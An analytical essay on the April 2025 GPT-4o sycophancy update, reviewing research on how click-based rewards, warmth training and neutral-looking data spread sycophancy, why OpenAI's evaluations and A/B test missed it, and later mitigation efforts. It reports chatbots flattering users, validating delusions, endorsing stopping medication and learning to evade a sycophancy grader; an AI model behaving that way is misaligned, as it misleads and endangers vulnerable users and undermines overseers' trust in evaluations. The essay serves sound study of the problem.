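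If sycophancy spread in the same way, it would stay rare wherever it had been rare before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o endorsed a plan to stop medication in 1% of the conversations where someone proposed it, and that training on everyday clicks tripled the odds of sycophancy everywhere. The rate would rise to only 2.9%. That could still mean many bad answers across all of ChatGPT's users, but most people who tried the same prompt would see nothing wrong.

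A habit of mentioning goblins is much simpler than a disposition to please, and it spread partly by another route. OpenAI had reused the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught later models the habit directly. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Training a model to be warm

An experiment on warmth comes closer to what happened in April, and one of its models was an earlier version of GPT-4o. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, to give warmer replies. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, describes the training data as 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages. The researchers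 rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style while trying to keep its content the same.

They then tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table shows how much more often the warm models gave wrong answers than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
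| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only roughly 4 points of the 11-point rise are sycophancy in response to the user's false belief, since the warm models made about 7 more errors per hundred questions even when the user had stated no belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average across tasks was 7.4.

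Fine-tuning in general does not seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o and two of the other models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test.

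The researchers hypothesize that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that models learn from, because people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort. If so, a reward that made HH friendlier could have made it more likely to accept false beliefs, particularly those of unhappy users. Meta's heart reward had already made a chatbot noticeably more cheerful.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as part of a warm style, so training on their rewritten replies may have taught the model some validation directly. They also used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward. Their questions had factual answers, unlike the question of how to respond to an angry user who wants to send a cruel message.

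A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but less consistent effect. It raised errors by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B when the question contained a false belief. The instruction to match the user's "vibe" in ChatGPT's original system prompt might therefore have broadened HH's sycophancy even without training on users' clicks.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Training can also make a model more sycophantic even when the examples contain almost no sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to its answers in 11 ways, and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time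 after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Those pairs did not obviously teach the model to give in. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

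The cause seems to have been the choice of models that wrote the answers. For half the pairs, the large Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training pushed OLMo toward whatever distinguished the two, including a habit that hardly appeared in the text. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

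Filtering the data did not remove the problem either. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method flagged as most responsible had little effect, and the tendency persisted even when the researchers discarded over 70% of the data. If training on clicks worked the same way, removing conversations about medication and delusions would not have protected HH.

It is less clear whether clicks work the same way. OLMo's developers drew half of their answer pairs from one strong model and one weak one, and clicks from ChatGPT users have no such structure. The effect also appeared with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which does not need pairs. But Blank and colleagues measured only whether a model abandons correct answers, so their results don't show whether that behavior also brings flattery or emotional validation.

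### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known example of broad generalisation, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models tested. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. In a second experiment, with medical data, stopping training early avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

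*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning changed models' internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This would be expected if training had shifted something general, although the resulting bad behaviour varied across questions.

A model can become more eager to please without becoming bad in general. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on sycophantic answers and found that other faults, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, rose by less than 5 percentage points. This pattern fits HH quite well, since most of its reported failures involved telling people what they wanted to hear.

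OpenAI has found a similar effect with good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and 3 got significantly worse. OpenAI's summary of the study lists sycophancy among the behaviours that improved.

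In two further experiments relevant to the April update, the improvement came from the reward rather than the subject of the conversations. When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When they kept the full range of conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the 10 tests they checked.

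This makes it more plausible that a small reward on some conversations could have altered GPT-4o's behaviour in others. But Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately rewarded broad traits, and honesty about a medical study has much in common with honesty about code. So their health experiment is stronger evidence that a trait carries over to new subjects than that rewarding one behaviour produces a different one. The improvement may also be partly due to caution, because the trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. The trained model still did better on most tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

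The effect can also be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an automated judge that rewarded values from a set of 20 that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately only 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

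### Is sycophancy one trait inside a model?

If praise, agreement and emotional validation all came from the same internal mechanism, rewarding one would tend to increase the others. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether praise and agreement share a mechanism. They averaged a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, over cases where it showed a behaviour and over cases where it did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that behaviour. Adding the direction to the model's activity while it writes, known as steering, shows whether the direction affects what the model does.

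The directions for praise, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims were largely separate. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward agreement with false claims changed the rate of that agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. The larger of its two side effects, on praise and on agreement with true claims, averaged about 1 point. The directions were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering toward praise changed the amount of praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

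This is evidence against a single disposition to please, but not decisive evidence. Researchers can steer one behaviour without changing the other, but a reward that favours both will increase both. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a cruder direction can shift several forms of sycophancy at once, which they use to explain the success of earlier work such as Anthropic's "persona vectors". Chen and colleagues introduced this automated method in 2025 to monitor and adjust traits including sycophancy. A single persona vector for all sycophancy might show that HH was internally more sycophantic than GG, but not which forms had changed.

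Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested mostly simple factual and arithmetic claims, such as a user saying that 18 − 12 = 5. They did not test emotional validation, which matters most for the dangerous April examples.

Other forms of sycophancy are represented separately in some models but not in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the internal directions that represent giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B the two directions were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B the similarity was −0.11. GPT-4o could resemble either model, but outsiders cannot examine its internal representations to check.

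### Do larger models generalise more?

GPT-4o is probably much larger than most of the models in these experiments, and size may make broad generalisation more likely. The most direct evidence comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that the larger models they tested were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. The correlation with size reached 0.90 in their medical experiment. But they studied harmful behaviour, not sycophancy.

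Studies disagree about whether larger models are more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, and Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in to objections more. But Yao and colleagues cite a comparison of 17 models in which greater size and training for reasoning strengthened resistance. They suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. A model may change its answer because the user's claim had a strong effect on it or because it held the answer weakly, and a simple count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these causes.

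These findings also concern how sycophantic large models are, not how far the effects of a reward spread. A large model could be very sycophantic because its training rewarded sycophancy everywhere. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment is more relevant. In it, warmth training made all five models less accurate, whatever their size. GPT-4o's broad effects in that experiment and in Schreiber and Goldstein's work are better evidence about the April update than a general rule about scale.

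### An experiment that could decide

Relationship troubles, anger and risky plans come up often enough in ChatGPT conversations that users' clicks most likely rewarded validation in those cases directly. Delusions are rarer, so HH or its reward model probably learned to favor validation in other conversations and applied it to delusions too.

OpenAI could begin with a check that requires no retraining. Staff would write pairs of answers to messages from deluded, angry or impulsive users, one validating the user and one challenging them, and score both with the thumbs reward. If the reward did not favour validation in these conversations, it could not have directly taught HH to validate such users. If it did, both explanations would remain possible.

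Deciding between them would mean retraining GPT-4o. Staff could sort prompts and clicks by whether they came from everyday conversations, such as coding and feedback on poems, or sensitive ones, such as those about mental health, anger or risky decisions. They could then train several versions from the same starting point and test each on new sensitive conversations. The table shows whether validation should rise, compared with a version trained on the same prompts without a thumbs reward.

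| Version | If clicks taught each behaviour directly | If the reward model generalised | If the chatbot generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks, rewarding all conversations | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Everyday clicks, rewarding all conversations | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Everyday clicks, rewarding everyday conversations only | No change | No change | Rises |

The last version matters most. If it validated delusions half as often as the first version, after subtracting the comparison version's rate from both, generalisation within the chatbot could account for about half the effect. OpenAI used similar logic in its goblin investigation when it tracked the words with and without the Nerdy prompt. Sorting the conversations would be the hardest part, because someone asking for feedback on a business plan may be in a manic episode.

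## Why did the checks before launch not stop it?

In April 2025 OpenAI checked each GPT-4o update with offline evaluations, safety evaluations, a small A/B test and hands-on testing by staff. HH, the update it later rolled back, did well on the first three, and OpenAI released it even though staff complained about its manner in the hands-on testing.

### Offline and safety evaluations

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the handful of April candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went on to A/B testing.

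OpenAI says the offline results "generally looked good", especially those on behaviour. The company tested personality, but its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. It has not published its personality tests. If they rewarded friendliness, HH may have scored well because of its flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of the checks before a launch.

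Good scores on maths and coding were weak evidence that a model wasn't sycophantic. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models became more sycophantic but mostly kept their maths scores.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whose forbidden requests the model should refuse. Many of the worst exchanges in April involved no such request. For example, a model that passes every refusal test can still congratulate a user who says they have stopped taking their medication.

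OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, which are much closer to what went wrong. It has not explained why these tests missed the problem. Perhaps the prompts were mostly questions, and HH did worst with people who had already made up their minds. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

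OpenAI used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, for frontier models and risky new product features. It expected the April update to be subtle, so it may not have red teamed the update.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2025) called it naive to separate a model's personality from its safety, given how much the public had already discussed chatbots persuading people of false things, but conceded that hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Predicting how a change of tone will affect people is harder than predicting what they could do with a recipe for a weapon.

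Georgetown Law puts the release in the context of cuts to OpenAI's safety work. On 10 April, the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before deployment. Neither change explains much about HH. More time on the same tests would not have revealed a fault that none of them measured, and a test for mass manipulation would probably have covered propaganda rather than praise for a café idea.

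### The A/B test

OpenAI judged its A/B tests by totals and averages of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH to the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has not published how many people took part, how long the test ran or how large HH's lead was.

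Within days of the full release, people were complaining about the same model, but the A/B result may still have been accurate. Users in the test saw only their own conversations, where a compliment may have seemed pleasant or even earned. After the release, users could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praised other people just as lavishly. The loudest critics may also have been unusual. OpenAI has never reported that HH's thumbs ratings fell after launch, so the average user may have liked it until the rollback.

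Serious harm to a few users also barely changes an average rating. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, if 100,000 people had tried HH in the A/B test (an invented figure), about 70 would have shown these signs. HH could have given all 70 terrible advice without visibly changing the average rating, and if they had liked the advice, the rating would have gone up.

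### What the testers noticed

OpenAI called its hands-on testing a "vibe check". Experienced model designers who knew the *Model Spec* well talked to each new model and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful. The company and its employees give different accounts of what these testers found in HH.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. In the Times account, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that HH felt off. According to the article, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

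Both accounts could be true. Testers may have described excessive validation in their formal feedback as a problem of tone, without using the word "sycophancy", and the Slack discussion may have been separate from that feedback. The article does not date the Slack channel. The order of the story implies that staff set it up before the launch, but they could have been discussing GPT-4o more generally, since OpenAI says that such discussions had gone on "for a while".

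The two descriptions of how serious the complaint was are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's "slightly off" is vague, while the over-the-top validation described in the Times is close to a definition of sycophancy. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down the warning, and the testers had a reason to remember it as clearer than it was. The Times account is more convincing because several employees contributed to it and it describes the fault the public found. If the Slack messages survive, their dates and wording could settle the matter.

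### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Nobody has publicly identified who made that decision, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed who had authorised the release among its open questions. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update and had introduced the measurement of how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that he overruled the testers, only that performance metrics won out over vibes.

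At the time, OpenAI did not treat problems with a model's personality and general behaviour as reasons to block a launch, so the testers could object but had no veto. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling them on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

OpenAI says the purpose of the vibe check was to "catch issues that automated evals or A/B tests might miss". If so, good results from the evaluations and the A/B test were poor grounds for dismissing a complaint from the vibe check, because it was meant to catch problems that those results didn't show.

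The company could also have delayed the update for a few days to look into the complaint. The *Model Spec* already contained examples of sycophancy, including unearned praise for a haiku, and staff could have run a few dozen similar prompts on both HH and GG with almost no effort.

### Why the A/B test shared the reward's blind spot

Training on clicks can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may predict clicks badly, so that the chatbot learns to write answers that real users don't like. Or it may predict clicks well, but users may click on answers that are bad for them. An A/B test is a good way to find the first problem, because real users won't click as predicted. It can't reveal the second if the developer judges the result by clicks, because users will click on the same kind of bad answers that were rewarded in training.

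In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for example, the live test was a success if judged by hearts alone. The researchers discovered the repeated goodbyes because they also looked at what the model was writing.

OpenAI's A/B test measured side-by-side choices and next-day returns as well as thumbs clicks. In principle, either of the first two could have exposed a model that won clicks with flattery and then annoyed people. But in a side-by-side choice, the same person still writes the prompt and judges the answer, an arrangement that John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, suspects of causing sycophancy. Daily returns may not help much either, since approval made participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more likely to say they would come back. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail.

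A newer experiment shows that users' ratings may be a poor measure of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to create four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One prioritised accuracy over agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They ran published tests on all four. They also randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one on two emails they had written.

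| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when users pushed for a wrong answer | Users' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Significantly lower than the others |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from no special instructions |

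A developer who chose between the versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one and had no reason to reject one that gave up correct answers almost every time a user pushed back. The published tests easily distinguished the versions.

Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed modest differences that OpenAI would detect with far more users. They also found no significant difference in how good the final emails were or in how often people changed their opinions, so they did not show that sycophancy left these users worse off. Their sycophantic versions only tied with the ordinary one, whereas HH won its A/B test, perhaps partly because of its real improvements in science and maths.

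### Choosing a winner adds more selection

Training had already selected for user approval, and picking the best-liked candidate selected for it again. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are five candidates whose sycophancy rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with the A/B score. The best of five typically has an A/B score about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would be about 3 points more sycophantic than a candidate picked at random (0.5 × 1.16 × 5). With 20 candidates, the difference would be nearly 5 points.

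This effect is modest compared with what a reward can do in training, and it disappears if sycophancy is unrelated to the score. But a developer who never trained on clicks could still make its model a little more sycophantic with every update by releasing whichever version users liked best. The earlier tests for intelligence and safety would not have prevented this, because they did not measure sycophancy.

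### Were the testers a better guide?

OpenAI's decision can be reasonably defended. A/B tests find faults that offline scores miss, and the failure of the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot showed up only in live use. Expert testers are few, have their own tastes, and may just dislike change. Jessica doubted that people's judgements of a model's personality would be stable or a good measure of an update's risk. A company that stopped every launch that felt slightly off to someone might never release anything, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers objected to updates that turned out to be fine.

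But testers' complaints can be worth heeding even when most of them are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one candidate model in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers complain about 80% of those and 30% of the others. Most complaints will then be false alarms. How much a good A/B result adds depends on how well sycophantic models tend to do in that test. The table assumes that models without the fault do well 60% of the time, and that the A/B result and the testers' complaints are unrelated except that both may depend on whether the model is sycophantic.

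| Evidence about a candidate | Chance that it is seriously sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Testers complain | 23% |
| Testers complain, and it does well in an A/B test where 90% of sycophantic models do well | 31% |
| Testers complain, and it does well in an A/B test where 10% of sycophantic models do well | 5% |

If users like flattery, a good A/B test result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. The result would have been reassuring only if sycophantic models usually did badly in the test, and OpenAI had no evidence that they did. It might have been a good answer to complaints that the model was too terse or refused too often, because users dislike those things and would have marked the model down.

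The case against the launch holds even if testers had no better judgement than users, because testers were the only people in the process looking for problems that users might enjoy.

### Was a sycophancy test available?

In April 2025, OpenAI was working on a test for sycophancy, but it was not ready. The company did not need to invent one, because Anthropic had had a test since 2022, built by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no equivalent. Anthropic's questions are public, as is a second set from research by Sharma and colleagues, and Georgetown Law links to both.

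Anthropic's questions cover philosophy, politics and language research, and the score is how often the model's answer matches the user's stated view. The agreement rates in the table from Naveed and Fain come from the language research questions. Such tests take little effort to run. Inspect Evals, a free collection of model tests, includes *Sycophancy Eval*, which runs the "Are you sure?" challenge from Sharma and colleagues' research with a single command.

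It is less certain whether these tests would have caught HH. They measure whether a model agrees with users' opinions and backs down on facts, while the complaints about HH were mostly about praise and emotional validation. Syco-bench's four tests measure whether a model takes the user's side in an argument, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. A model's scores on the four are only weakly related, so it could pass one and fail another badly. The set from Sharma and colleagues would have been a better choice than Anthropic's, because one part checks whether feedback becomes warmer when users say the work is their own.

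Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote on 8 May 2025 that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". Adler also thought it was unclear whether ChatGPT had since been fixed.

A low agreement score doesn't prove that a model is fixed. If a test presents users on each side of a two-sided question equally often, a model that ignores their views will agree with about half of them. A score of 90% suggests sycophancy, but a score of 20% suggests that the developer has over-corrected and the model now contradicts people for the sake of it. A developer who only tried to lower the score would reward this needless contradiction.

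Futurism reports that Adler later ran the transcript of Allan Brooks, the user who developed delusions and sued, through classifiers, which are programs that label each message. OpenAI had built these classifiers and released them publicly in 2025 as part of its research with MIT. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

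Those figures show that OpenAI had developed a way to look for this behaviour in real chats, which it could not do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals. But they describe one conversation already known to have gone badly, so they don't show how often the classifiers would flag a healthy one. They also don't measure HH or whether the rollback worked.

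## What did OpenAI change, and did sycophancy fall?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised on 29 April 2025 to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback, let more people test models before release, and offer several default personalities. On 2 May, it also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, test for sycophancy before deployment, sometimes run an opt-in alpha test, and tell users about every update to ChatGPT's models, however subtle. By December 2026, it had clearly kept some of these promises, but others are hard to check because only OpenAI has the records.

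### The GPT-5 sycophancy score

The best evidence that OpenAI began testing for sycophancy is the section on it in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025.

While training GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and used the score as a reward signal. This signal discouraged sycophancy, unlike a reward added in the April update, which probably encouraged it. OpenAI then ran an offline evaluation on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. It also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests.

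| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

OpenAI calls its offline results scores and does not explain the scale, but journalists have often turned them into percentages. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. An average score of 0.145 could come from a few extremely flattering answers or from many slightly flattering ones. Even if the scores were percentages, they would not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose messages that might cause trouble.

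The live figures are closer to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall. For example, a 69% fall would leave about 1.6% of GPT-4o's responses sycophantic if the original rate had been 5%, and about 6% if it had been 20%. The figures also use the version of GPT-4o in use that summer as the baseline, so they don't measure how sycophantic HH, the withdrawn April version, had been.

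Still, these tests filled a gap that had helped the April update through. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy both offline and in live tests.

A bigger worry is that OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to evaluate it, and does not say whether the same grader produced both sets. If it did, part of the fall could come from GPT-5 learning which kinds of flattery the grader missed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) that training against visible sycophancy teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing, which he considered more dangerous in the long run. He accepted that subtler sycophancy was a large improvement for the time being.

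### What outside tests found

Tests with different graders help settle this. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand to test the product people actually use. The researchers also ran the same 14 scenarios through OpenAI's API.

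Two research assistants graded each reply for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on the bad behaviours. This is good support for OpenAI's claim of a large fall, because the graders had no part in GPT-5's training.

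GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The averages are weighted by strength, so a score near one could mean one mild compliment in every reply or one severe case in every three replies. Either would be a lot in a conversation with someone who seems to be losing touch with reality.

GPT-5 did adapt better over the course of a conversation. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the user's state got worse.

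The audit covered only 14 conversations for each model in each interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). The researchers used temporary chats, which switch off memory, so they could not test OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

These results also cast doubt on much other research. Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but their scores may not describe what ChatGPT's users see. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help only one-fortieth as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved better through the API.

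In summer 2025, before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. The sycophantic models included GPT-4o, which fits the evidence that the version restored by the rollback was still sycophantic, though less so.

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic looked for sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people sought guidance from its chatbot, Claude. It used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. According to the results Willison quotes, Claude showed sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

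The relationships figure is probably more serious than the spirituality figure, because relationships were one of the four most common subjects and spirituality was not, and because it is hard to say what frankness requires when someone asks about their faith. Anthropic was grading its own product, and its 9% can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.145, since one is a share of whole conversations and the other is an average score on selected messages. But the spread between subjects is a good reason to distrust any single number, because a chatbot could improve on average while staying sycophantic with people who are deciding whether to leave a partner.

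Research on the wider industry is less encouraging. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had got worse. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that researchers in Cincinnati and Texas could get chatbots to repeat that the Earth is flat by objecting enough times. The University of Cincinnati added that AI companies had made substantial changes since that study. Both findings are consistent with a fall in sycophancy at OpenAI in 2025, but they make it less safe to assume that the fall has lasted.

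### Newer models and the promise to block launches

OpenAI's later system cards don't show whether sycophancy has fallen. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the new default models OpenAI gave ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, but readers can't use these cards to extend the series of scores that began with 0.145 and 0.052.

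Both cards report tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI introduced a test for this in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers an update of 3 October 2025. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short when users were in distress. This was a further improvement on GPT-5, so the August model still had substantial room to improve.

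Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap but are different. For example, a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

The August 2026 card is more useful for checking OpenAI's separate commitment to block launches over behaviour "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Before releasing the new models, OpenAI tested them in long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke bad answers. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

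| Subject | Previous default (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of replies about self-harm that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model anyway, explaining that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

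This looks uncomfortably like April 2025, when OpenAI also let reassuring live results outweigh a warning. In OpenAI's favour, the live experiments counted bad responses, whereas the April test mostly measured what users liked. The simulated conversations were also deliberately hard, and Sol did better on self-harm than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9%. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a live experiment could easily miss a real increase in bad responses. The promise was supposed to cover cases like this, where an imperfect test showed a problem and the live data did not.

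OpenAI has made some behaviour tests binding. For example, Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations, which OpenAI describes as "blocking", before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But the alignment tests in the card mostly concern deceiving users and getting around restrictions, and there is no known case of OpenAI holding back a model because it was too sycophantic.

### Feedback, early testing and release notes

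OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction relates most directly to the April reward. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It gave no weights or definitions, and has not made clear whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks still contribute to a training reward.

OpenAI also wrote that it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a longer-term measure than clicks, but they are also close to the measure on which HH beat the other versions in the April A/B test. If "long-term satisfaction" mostly means that people return, optimising for it could bring sycophancy back, though more slowly.

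OpenAI kept training on users' behaviour. GPT-5 included a router that selected which version of the model answered each message. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. This is less risky than rewarding the answers themselves, because the router only selects a model. But if users preferred the more flattering model, the router could learn to send their messages to it.

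OpenAI has also used feedback without rewarding approval. For Astra, it collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, then checked whether the new model repeated them.

OpenAI broadened its behaviour tests beyond sycophancy, as it had promised. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) describes an evaluation of political bias that OpenAI published in October 2025. One of the faults it measures is amplifying a user's emotional political language, which is similar to the "fueling anger" of the April update.

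Of the changes OpenAI promised, the opt-in alpha phase has the least evidence of being carried out. It is unclear whether any ChatGPT model has gone through one. OpenAI said it would use one only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase for every update without breaking its promise.

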